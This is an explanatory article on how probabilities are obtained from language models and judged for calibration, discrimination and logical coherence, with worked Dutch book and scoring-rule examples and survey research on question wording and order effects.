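# Probabilities stated by AI systems: coherence, calibration and the effects of question wording and order

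## What it means to ask an AI system for a probability

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and the chance that its answer is right, it may write "Canberra, 95%". The 95% is a probability report, which is a number between 0 and 1 (or a percentage) that someone obtains from a model as its answer to how likely something is. Researchers want to know whether these numbers match how often things turn out to be true, whether a model's numbers for related questions are consistent with each other, and how much the numbers depend on how the question is asked.

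People act on these numbers. A reader who sees 95% may not bother to look the answer up, and software increasingly acts on a model's probability without anyone reading it. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a program that sends a customer's message to the billing team when the probability that the customer is asking for a refund exceeds a threshold. Some hopes for AI safety also depend on these numbers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, treat training in stated confidence as one component of honesty. They call a model honest if it can put into words everything it represents internally and misrepresents none of it. They argue that such a model could tell people about a mistaken or malign internal state, which people could then address.

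### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a probability from an AI system is to ask for one. If the model writes "95%" in its answer, that number is called a verbalized probability. Asking works with any system that produces text, including commercial models whose owners let outsiders see only the text.

A researcher with more access to the model can read off the probability of "Canberra" directly instead of asking for it, because before each token the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model never states this token probability. Lin and colleagues point out that it measures uncertainty about words, and a claim can be worded in many ways. The probability is split among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The city of Canberra", so each may get a fairly low probability even when the model has no uncertainty about the fact.

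Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four collections and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. A program with a threshold at 0.5 would therefore treat a typical answer in opposite ways depending on the text before it.

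One can also ask the same question many times. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a model asked twenty times for the capital of Australia might answer Canberra eighteen times and Sydney twice. The share of answers that agree, 0.9, is then taken as the model's probability for Canberra. This method requires deciding which answers count as the same. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew sixteen answers per question and had a language model group them by meaning. They also state an assumption that most users of the method leave unstated, that the variation in a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the world. This assumption can fail, because the variation comes from the way the program picks tokens, and a model can give the same false answer all twenty times.

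The last method shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave their models a question ("Who was the first president of the United States?"), a proposed answer (George Washington) and two lettered options, True and False. They then read the probability the model assigned to the letter for True and called it P(True). This is also a token probability, but it is the probability of a single letter, so different phrasings of the answer no longer split it.

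A probability reported by an AI model is always specific to an elicitation protocol, the full set of choices used to obtain it: the wording, the context, the answer scale, the order of the questions, whether they are asked separately or together, and how the number is read from the output. No protocol yields the model's "real" probability, with the others as approximations.

### What the number is about

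The question "How likely is rain in Canberra tomorrow?" is about an event in the world, while "How likely is it that your answer is right?" is about the model's own answer. The second probability can be interpreted only alongside that answer. For example, if a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a 5% probability of being right is excellent, because the capital is Canberra. Checking the rain forecast requires waiting to see whether it rains, while checking the answer about the capital requires only an answer key.

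Kadavath and colleagues distinguish questions about the world from questions about the model slightly differently. Whether George Washington was the first president is a fact about the world even if the model proposed him, so they count P(True) as a question about the world. For a question about the model, they trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. In a counterexample they credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random.

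### Scoring ten reports by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a probability that each answer is right. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Stated probability | Answer right? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.0001 |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.0009 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 0.93 | no | 0.8649 |
| 0.91 | yes | 0.0081 |
| 0.89 | no | 0.7921 |
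| 0.87 | no | 0.7569 |
| 0.85 | no | 0.7225 |
| 0.83 | no | 0.6889 |
| 0.81 | no | 0.6561 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. This model is badly calibrated. It gave five answers probabilities from 0.90 to 0.99, averaging 0.95, and four of the five were right (0.80), a gap of 0.15. It gave another five probabilities from 0.80 to 0.89, averaging 0.85, and none were right, a gap of 0.85. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Each bin here holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.50.

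The choice of bins affects the ECE more than one would like. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, as the calculation above effectively does. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of reports in each, which here would give every report its own bin and raise the ECE to 0.536. Larger samples reduce the difference but don't eliminate it.

Discrimination is how well the reports rank true claims above false ones, and the same model is excellent at it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true claim gets a higher number than a randomly drawn false one. Four right answers and six wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher number in all but one, where it has 0.91 and the wrong answer has 0.93. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96. Random numbers would get 0.5 on average.

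The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The last column adds up to 4.493, so this model's score is 0.449. Stating 0.5 every time would have given a better score, 0.25, without providing any information about which answers were right.

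The ranking of the numbers still contains information about which answers are right. Replacing every number in the nineties with 0.8 and every number in the eighties with 0 lowers the Brier score to 0.08, although these replacements were chosen using the answers, so a fair test would need new questions. When the ranking is good, bad calibration can often be corrected this way without changing the model. Relabelling can't help if a model gives the same number to its right and wrong answers.

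A model can get a perfect ECE by stating the same probability for every answer. If it states 0.4 for each of ten answers and four are right, all the answers fall in one bin and the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the Brier score is 0.24. Matta and colleagues use this constant forecaster to argue that calibration can't be the only test. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so a model that is calibrated on the full set may not be calibrated on a single topic or on the hard questions.

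The Brier score resists this trick because it is a proper scoring rule, a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let the forecaster believe that rain has probability *q* and state *p*. The expected penalty is

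*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. Without the squaring, the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome, which rewards exaggeration: a forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7, but only 0.30 for stating 1. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians developed proper scoring rules into a principled way to assess forecasts in the 1970s, for use in meteorology, economics and psychology. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, as Lin and colleagues note of their own version of it.

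### The first studies of stated confidence

The questions in this field took their present form in three papers from 2022 and 2023, which studied models that are now several generations old.

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalized probability". They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to its success rate on problems of that type. They then tested the model on other kinds of problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated numbers had a better Brier score (0.220) than the answer's token probability (0.374) or a constant guess (0.341). On multiplication and division, the stated numbers scored 0.155, slightly worse than the constant guess (0.153) and much worse than the token probability (0.104).

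Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked mostly with token probabilities, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as long as the prompt showed the options and labelled them with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. P(True) was poorly calibrated, with values mostly near 50%, when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably calibrated when it contained twenty. P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia, which they had trained it on, but often poorly calibrated on other material.

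A year later, the models in wide use had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, further training that rewards answers people prefer, and there were signs that this made their token probabilities less well calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the probabilities models stated were often better calibrated. For the ChatGPT of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions was 0.140 when they used the share of sampled answers that agreed, and 0.068 when they used the stated probability. On science exam questions, stating a probability lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. The first version of Claude, however, did worse on the science questions when it stated a probability (0.265) than when they used the share of agreeing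 samples (0.216).

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This is a plausible account of where the numbers come from in a model that hasn't been trained for calibration. It fits the GPT-3 experiment less well. Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's strengths there differ so much from a person's that copying human confidence would fail, and they checked that cues such as the size of the integers didn't explain the result. The position paper accepts that people can impose calibration from outside. On its argument, though, a number doesn't deserve trust just because it sounds like something a careful person would say.

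"Just ask" also did not settle which method to use. Matta and colleagues tried three of the methods on one 2025 model with hard factual questions. The share of sampled answers that agreed had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for the two methods that question the model about its answer.

### Numbers that fit together

Unlike the measures discussed so far, coherence can be checked without knowing outcomes, because it compares reports with each other. A set of reports is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a simple example of incoherence, in which a system judging a single case puts the probability that the evidence supports a claim at 0.7 and the probability that it doesn't at 0.6. These probabilities sum to 1.3, so no distribution agrees with both, and a bettor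 could exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being coherent, as a counterexample from Kato shows. To apply it to the refund messages, suppose half of all messages ask for a refund. When asked "Does this message ask for a refund?", a model answers 1 or 0 and is always right. When asked "Does this message ask for something other than a refund?", it always answers 0.5, the base rate. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, since exactly half the messages do ask for something else. But the two answers for each message add up to 1.5 or 0.5, when they should add up to 1.

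The opposite case is a dogmatist who gives probability 1 to Sydney being the capital of Australia, 0 to Canberra, 0 to Melbourne, and 0 to "some city other than Sydney". These numbers are coherent, so they would pass a test of coherence alone. A system can even be coherent while ignoring the question. Li and colleagues observe that when exactly one of three labels applies, a system that always gives 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to its negation passes every check they devised.

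### When wording ought to matter

A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by presenting a logically equivalent question differently. An order effect is a change in the answer caused by the position of a question, or of its answer options, in a sequence. We can call either effect a mistake only if we know that the change gave the model no reason to answer differently, which is harder to establish than it seems.

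"Will it rain in Canberra tomorrow?" clearly asks for the same thing whether the answer is a single probability or a choice between yes and no with a probability for each. Yet Kato cites an example from the documentation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, in which one question received 0.22 in the first format and 0.01 for "yes" in the second. "Will it stay dry?" is a different question, but probability theory requires its probability and that of rain to add up to 1.

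Other changes to a question add evidence, so the answer should change too. For example, a model should give a higher probability of rain tomorrow if the question mentions a storm warning. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when they put a relevant source text before a trivia question or a helpful hint before a mathematics problem. It also responded sensibly to misleading hints. A list of options can add evidence too. A reader who trusts the question "Is it Sydney or Melbourne?" will conclude that the answer is one of the two, whereas "Is it Sydney?" doesn't rule out any other city.

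Some wordings fall in between because they are logically equivalent but suggest different things in conversation. English speakers often ask "Isn't it going to rain?" when they already expect rain, so the phrasing hints at an answer. Li and colleagues therefore asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?"

The order of options and questions needs the same care. Canberra's position in a list of options is not evidence about Australia's capital. But earlier questions and answers in a conversation remain part of the text that the model works from, and a question about the city to which Australia's parliament moved in 1927 largely reveals the answer to a later question about the capital. Asking the two in the opposite order can therefore change the reported probabilities without any fault in the model. A program that acts on those probabilities can't distinguish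 such a change from an error. If it flags claims above some threshold, an order or phrasing that somebody chose without much thought may determine which claims it flags.

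## What probability theory requires of a set of answers

Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is to rain in Canberra tomorrow and gets 0.7, then asks in a new session how likely it is not to rain and gets 0.6. If P is the claim that it will rain, the model gave 0.7 for P and 0.6 for not-P. These two answers add up to 1.3, like the incoherent pair in Li and colleagues' example, and a reader can work out every measure of their incoherence with a pocket calculator.

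### The rules that connect answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the three axioms behind the rules. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1. If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The complement rule follows from these axioms. For example, the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1 because exactly one of them must happen. The probabilities in any partition also add up to 1. A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, such as no rain, up to 5 mm of rain, and more than 5 mm.

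When two claims can both be true, the axioms set bounds on the probability that both are true and on the probability that at least one is. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.8 in Canberra and 0.5 in Sydney. Rain in both cities can't be more likely than rain in Sydney, so its probability is at most 0.5. It is also at least 0.3, because the probability that at least one city stays dry is at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. By similar reasoning, the probability of rain in at least one city is between 0.8 and 1. The probabilities of "both" and "at least one" must also add up to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so each determines the other.

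The probability of Q given P is the share of P's probability in which Q is also true, so multiplying it by the probability of P gives the probability of both. The law of total probability follows. If a forecaster gives a storm warning a 0.5 chance of being issued, and rain a 0.9 chance with a warning and a 0.3 chance without one, the forecaster's probability of rain has to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

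*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten such rules into tests. The last column of the table shows how a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question would do.

| Questions | Rule | Does 0.5 every time pass? |
|---|---|---|
| P; P reworded | equal | yes |
| P; not-P | add up to 1 | yes |
| P; Q, where P implies Q | P no higher than Q | yes |
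| P; Q; both | "both" at least P + Q − 1 (and at least 0), at most the smaller of P and Q | yes |
| P; Q; either | "either" at least the larger of P and Q, at most P + Q (and at most 1) | yes |
| P; Q; both; either | P + Q = both + either | yes |
| P; Q without P; either | either = P + (Q without P) | no |
| P; Q given P; both | P × (Q given P) = both | no |
| P; Q given P; R given both; all three | the first three multiply to the fourth | no |
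| P; Q; P given Q; P given not-Q | law of total probability | yes |

A forecaster who knows nothing passes seven times out of ten, so tests that use only a few rules can be misleading. Answers can also pass every test on two questions at a time and still be incoherent. If a model gives 0.45 to each of the three rainfall outcomes, any two add up to 0.9, which is allowed, but all three add up to 1.35.

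### Betting against the answers

In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published a way to test all the rules at once. His test treats each answer as the price of a bet. If the answer for rain is 0.7, anyone may buy or sell, for 0.7, a bet that pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. A Dutch book is a combination of such bets that loses money for whoever set the prices, whatever happens. De Finetti's theorem states that one exists exactly when no probability distribution agrees with the prices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends the theorem for evaluating language models because it works in both directions. A Dutch book shows that the answers are incoherent, and if none exists, no further test of coherence on the same answers can find a fault.

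The reason is geometric. Atoms are the most specific outcomes that the questions distinguish. The Canberra pair has two, rain and no rain. Someone who knew the outcome would answer (1, 0) if it was going to rain and (0, 1) if it wasn't. Each probability distribution over the atoms gives a weighted average of these two points, so the coherent pairs are exactly the points on the line segment between them. The pair (0.7, 0.6) lies off this segment. With more questions, the coherent answers form a solid shape with flat sides. A flat surface can always separate this shape from a point outside it, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

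To measure how incoherent a set of answers is, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i* and *b*ᵢ the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in atom *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor's profit in atom *j* is

Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

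The bettor chooses stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible, while keeping the total stake, Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ|, at or below 1. Without this limit, doubling every bet would double the profit. This problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

The bettor's best plan against the Canberra pair is to sell half a unit of each bet. The bettor collects 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 and pays out 0.5 whether it rains or not, so the guaranteed profit is 0.15.

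The same number is the distance from the stated answers to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. Moving the pair to 0.55 and 0.45 changes each answer by 0.15, and no coherent pair is closer. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals this distance. Half of the proof shows that the profit can't exceed the distance. Suppose some coherent set of probabilities lies within 0.15 of every stated answer. Under those probabilities, no bet at the stated prices has an expected profit above 0.15 per unit staked, so no combination of bets does either. A profit that the bettor makes in every atom can't be larger than the expected profit, so it is also at most 0.15.

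Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit on the wide one makes 0.0334 ÷ 3 = 0.01113 whatever the stock does. Raising the first two answers by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

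The measure divides the error by the number of bets, so the same arithmetical error gets a lower score when more answers share it. If the probabilities of an event and its complement added up to 0.0334 more or less than 1, the guaranteed profit would be 0.0167, because the bettor would spread the stake over two bets instead of three.

### A lower error whatever happens

Incoherence is also a disadvantage for someone who never bets, as a comparison of the Canberra pair with the nearest coherent pair shows. Each pair's score here is the sum of its two squared errors, whereas the Brier score is their average.

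| Answers for P and not-P | Total if it rains | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.450 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair's total error is 0.045 lower in both cases, so statisticians say that it dominates the original pair. The point (0.55, 0.45) is where the perpendicular from (0.7, 0.6) meets the segment of coherent pairs. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that point reduces the squared distance to each end of the segment by the squared length of the perpendicular, 2 × 0.15² = 0.045.

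De Finetti proved this for squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to continuous proper scoring rules. Their result is that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and no other forecast scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. Their proof uses the same step of moving to the nearest coherent point, but replaces ordinary distance with a generalised distance derived from the scoring rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes the result as holding for scores that are continuous, strictly proper and additive, meaning that the total is a sum over the separate events.

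The argument against incoherence fails if the scoring rule isn't proper. Under absolute error, for example, both Canberra pairs score 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't. For any pair of answers to P and not-P, the totals for the two outcomes add up to 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases.

Dominance still allows a coherent forecast to have a larger error than an incoherent one. A forecaster who says 0.05 for rain and 0.95 for no rain is coherent, but if it rains, the total error is 1.805, four times that of the incoherent pair.

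### The logarithmic version

Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1, so they used a logarithmic score. They also replaced the limit on total stakes with a market maker, a dealer who always quotes a price and changes it as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from *p*₀ to *p* earns log *p* − log *p*₀ if the claim turns out true and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *p*₀) if it turns out false, using natural logarithms. The incoherence score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

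Let the market maker start with the model's answers, 0.7 for P and 0.6 for not-P. The trader moves P to *p* and not-P to 1 − *p*, which makes the prices coherent. If it rains, the trader earns

(log *p* − log 0.7) + (log *p* − log 0.4) = 2 log *p* − log 0.28.

The 0.4 is there because not-P has turned out false, and the market maker started by giving a probability of 0.4 to that. If it doesn't rain, the trader earns

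2 log(1 − *p*) − log(0.3 × 0.6) = 2 log(1 − *p*) − log 0.18.

Raising *p* increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = √(0.28/0.18) ≈ 1.247, so *p* ≈ 0.555. Substituting this into either expression gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.095, which is the size of the violation. The repaired probability of rain is 0.555.

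Paleka and colleagues use the same numbers in a different test, in which a model gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of one question. The calculation is identical because 0.6 for not-P implies 0.4 for P. The squared-error repair is the ordinary average of 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.55. The logarithmic repair converts them to odds, 7 to 3 and 2 to 3, and takes the geometric mean. For most of the more complicated rules, they find the repair numerically. When a question has a condition that isn't met, the trader earns nothing on it, as if the bet were cancelled.

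In their tests, a set of answers fails if the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit when a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The Canberra pair fails this test by a wide margin.

### Should a model's answers be coherent?

This mathematics does not prove that incoherent answers are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the difficulties with drawing that conclusion about people, and most of them also apply to models. A person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. Incoherent prices can also guarantee a gain. If someone buys half a unit of each Canberra bet at the model's prices, the seller makes 0.15 whatever happens. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the matching argument for being incoherent the Czech Book argument.

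The betting argument also assumes that someone who ought to pay one amount for one bet and another amount for a second ought to pay the sum for both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this the Package Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a person has four dollars and needs two for the bus. That person might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each but refuse to take both.

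The best reply goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay. On a popular reading, the lost money only illustrates the real defect, which is that an incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The Canberra pair has this defect, because a program that cancels a picnic when the probability of rain exceeds 0.5 will cancel it, while a program that goes ahead when the probability of no rain exceeds 0.5 will hold it. The dominance argument gives a reason for coherence without using bets, though its additive score makes an assumption much like the Package Principle.

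With language models, it is also unclear whose beliefs should be coherent. A model can answer as a cautious meteorologist after one prompt and as a cheerful tour guide after another, and it isn't obvious that the two should agree. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role, and acknowledges that some researchers reject rational-choice standards for language models altogether. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of the model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. On this view, incoherent answers don't show that the model is irrational, but users still can't safely use them together.

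Separate sessions raise a similar problem. If one weather forecaster says 0.7 for rain and another says 0.6 for no rain, they disagree, but neither is incoherent. Two sessions with a model resemble two forecasters in that they share no memory, but the resemblance is limited. Human forecasters usually disagree because they have different information or training, while two sessions run the same model. If the prompts contain the same evidence, only the question and the random choice of tokens differ. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each question five times in separate sessions, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Randomness therefore can't explain most of that model's incoherence. They kept the sessions separate because many users' questions reach a model that way.

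Other models may vary more from run to run, and a test should allow for that. Paleka and colleagues point out that nobody would discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Their second measure compares each violation with the scatter expected from a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event happens. For the Canberra pair, the standard deviation of the sum would be 0.05 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.034. The actual excess of 0.3 is about nine standard deviations, and they tolerate up to 2.58. The figure of 400 is a choice about how strict the test should be, not an estimate of how much any real model varies.

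The objection that no finite reasoner can be coherent about everything does limit the standard. Full coherence requires probability 1 for every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and is less than certain of it. That person is strictly incoherent, but it would be strange to call them less rational than someone who refuses to have an opinion. Finding a Dutch book can also be too hard. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* shows that deciding whether a set of bets guarantees a profit can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true in every case, a problem with no known fast method. The linear program has the same problem because, although it is fast relative to the number of atoms, thirty unrelated yes-or-no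 questions have 2³⁰ atoms, more than a billion.

A fair standard requires coherence only within small groups of questions whose logical connections are obvious, because logic is too complex to expect coherence across everything a model could say. A model that gives 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain fails this standard. A researcher who applies the standard has to choose the groups.

### How the questions affect the score

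The choice of questions affects the result. The answer 0.7 for rain is coherent by itself, and its incoherence score rises from 0 to 0.15 only when someone also asks about no rain. As Andrews and Sarkar note, adding a question can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new bet. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher didn't ask the questions that would have exposed a contradiction. A fair comparison of two models requires asking both the same questions.

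Answers near 0 and 1 also tend to get good coherence scores, because inconsistencies between them are usually small in absolute terms. The dogmatist about Australia's capital, who answered only 0 or 1, is the extreme case. Suppose a model gives a flood a probability of 0.001 and no flood a probability of 0.99. The second answer implies a probability of 0.01 for a flood, ten times the first, which would matter a great deal to an insurer. But the answers add up to 0.991, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked is only 0.0045.

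The logarithmic score partly solves this problem. Paleka and colleagues compare the pair (0.5, 0.6) with the pair (0.89, 0.01). Both miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, so both give a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit staked, but their logarithmic scores are about 0.010 and 0.057. The flood answers score only 0.0047, less than half the threshold for failure. A forecaster's answers about rare events could therefore be inconsistent with each other by a factor of ten and still pass.

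## How question wording and order change people's answers

Survey researchers began measuring framing and order effects in people around 1940, and researchers who study language models have borrowed many of their designs. People remember what an interviewer has just asked them, get tired and want to look consistent, but a model may not behave the same way for the same reasons. The survey findings are therefore hypotheses about models, which the borrowed designs can test.

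### Giving half the sample a different question

In a split-ballot experiment, a researcher randomly divides a sample in half and gives each half a different version of a question. The halves differ only by chance, so a gap in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the difference between the versions. The design measures the effect on the group but can't identify which individuals would have answered differently, because each person sees only one version. Showing people both versions would tempt them to make their second answer match their first. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this problem by asking each version in a separate session.

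Donald Rugg reported the best-known example in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). Interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 46% said yes. When they asked a similar sample whether it should allow such speeches, 62% said no. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, yet the second wording produced 16 percentage points more support for the restriction. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and described the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become more tolerant of the speeches by then, but the gap remained. Bregje Holleman pooled the later experiments in *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999) and found the same gap on average, but its size varied so widely between questions that adding a fixed number of points can't convert "forbid" answers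 into "allow" answers.

The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In September 1997, Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes for Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone would seldom move a rating by more than six points, so both shifts are probably real, although Clinton's is only slightly larger than that.

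An earlier question can also change the answer to a later one on a broader subject. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 in which 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country. The figure was 88% among those who had just answered a question about George W. Bush's performance as president. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect of question order when they asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity in Germany and in Europe. A study of that size could miss a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as the effect of the Bush question.

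### What happens between the question and the answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, divides answering a question into four stages. The respondent works out what the question means, retrieves relevant information from memory, forms a judgement from it, and fits the judgement to the available answers. A change to the questionnaire can affect any of these stages. The Bush question probably affected retrieval by reminding people of an unpopular president just before they judged the state of the country. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the judgement itself may have changed, because people who had just rated one of two close political partners had a standard for rating the other.

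The forbid/allow asymmetry is harder to classify. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", which suggests that people understand the two questions differently. In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz argued for another possibility, that people with no strong view say no to both questions because they are unwilling either to ban the speeches or to approve of them. On this account, the two halves of the sample hold the same opinions, and their answers differ because people with weak opinions have to choose between yes and no.

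Schwarz went on to argue that people treat a questionnaire as a conversation, in which they assume that each remark is relevant and that a speaker doesn't ask for the same information twice. He tested this with Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (1991), using questions about satisfaction with one's marriage and with life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first, as expected if the marriage question brought the marriage to mind. When the researchers kept the marriage question first but introduced the two questions as a pair, the correlation fell to 0.18. People probably took the life question to be about the rest of their life, since they had already described their marriage. Having just thought about their marriage can't explain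 the fall, because they had done so in both marriage-first versions.

Even the numbers on an answer scale can affect what people think the question means. In another experiment, Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans to rate how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale. When the points were numbered from 0 to 10, 34% chose 5 or lower. When they were numbered from −5 to 5, only 13% chose 0 or lower, which is the same part of the scale. People seem to have read 0 as an absence of success and −5 as outright failure. If so, many of them were answering different questions, and the difference in their answers was not a mistake.

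### A regularity in order effects

Order effects look haphazard, since one pair of questions pulls ratings together and another pushes them apart. Wang and Busemeyer derived a rule that should hold in both cases. Ask two yes-or-no questions, A and B, in both orders, and count the people who say yes to one and no to the other. The QQ equality (for "quantum question") states that this share is the same in both orders:

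*P*(A yes, then B no) + *P*(A no, then B yes) = *P*(B yes, then A no) + *P*(B no, then A yes).

The table shows how the rule applies to the Clinton and Gore poll. The table includes only people who answered yes or no to both questions, so its ratings are higher than the published ones.

| Whom respondents called honest | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
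| Only Clinton | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Only Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| Neither | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Total with one yes and one no | 22.14% | 22.46% |

Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by 7 points and lowered the share who trusted neither by almost 8. The share who trusted only one hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. But with 447 people in one group and 432 in the other, a difference of up to about 5.5 points would not have been statistically significant, so the data can't establish that the two shares are this close.

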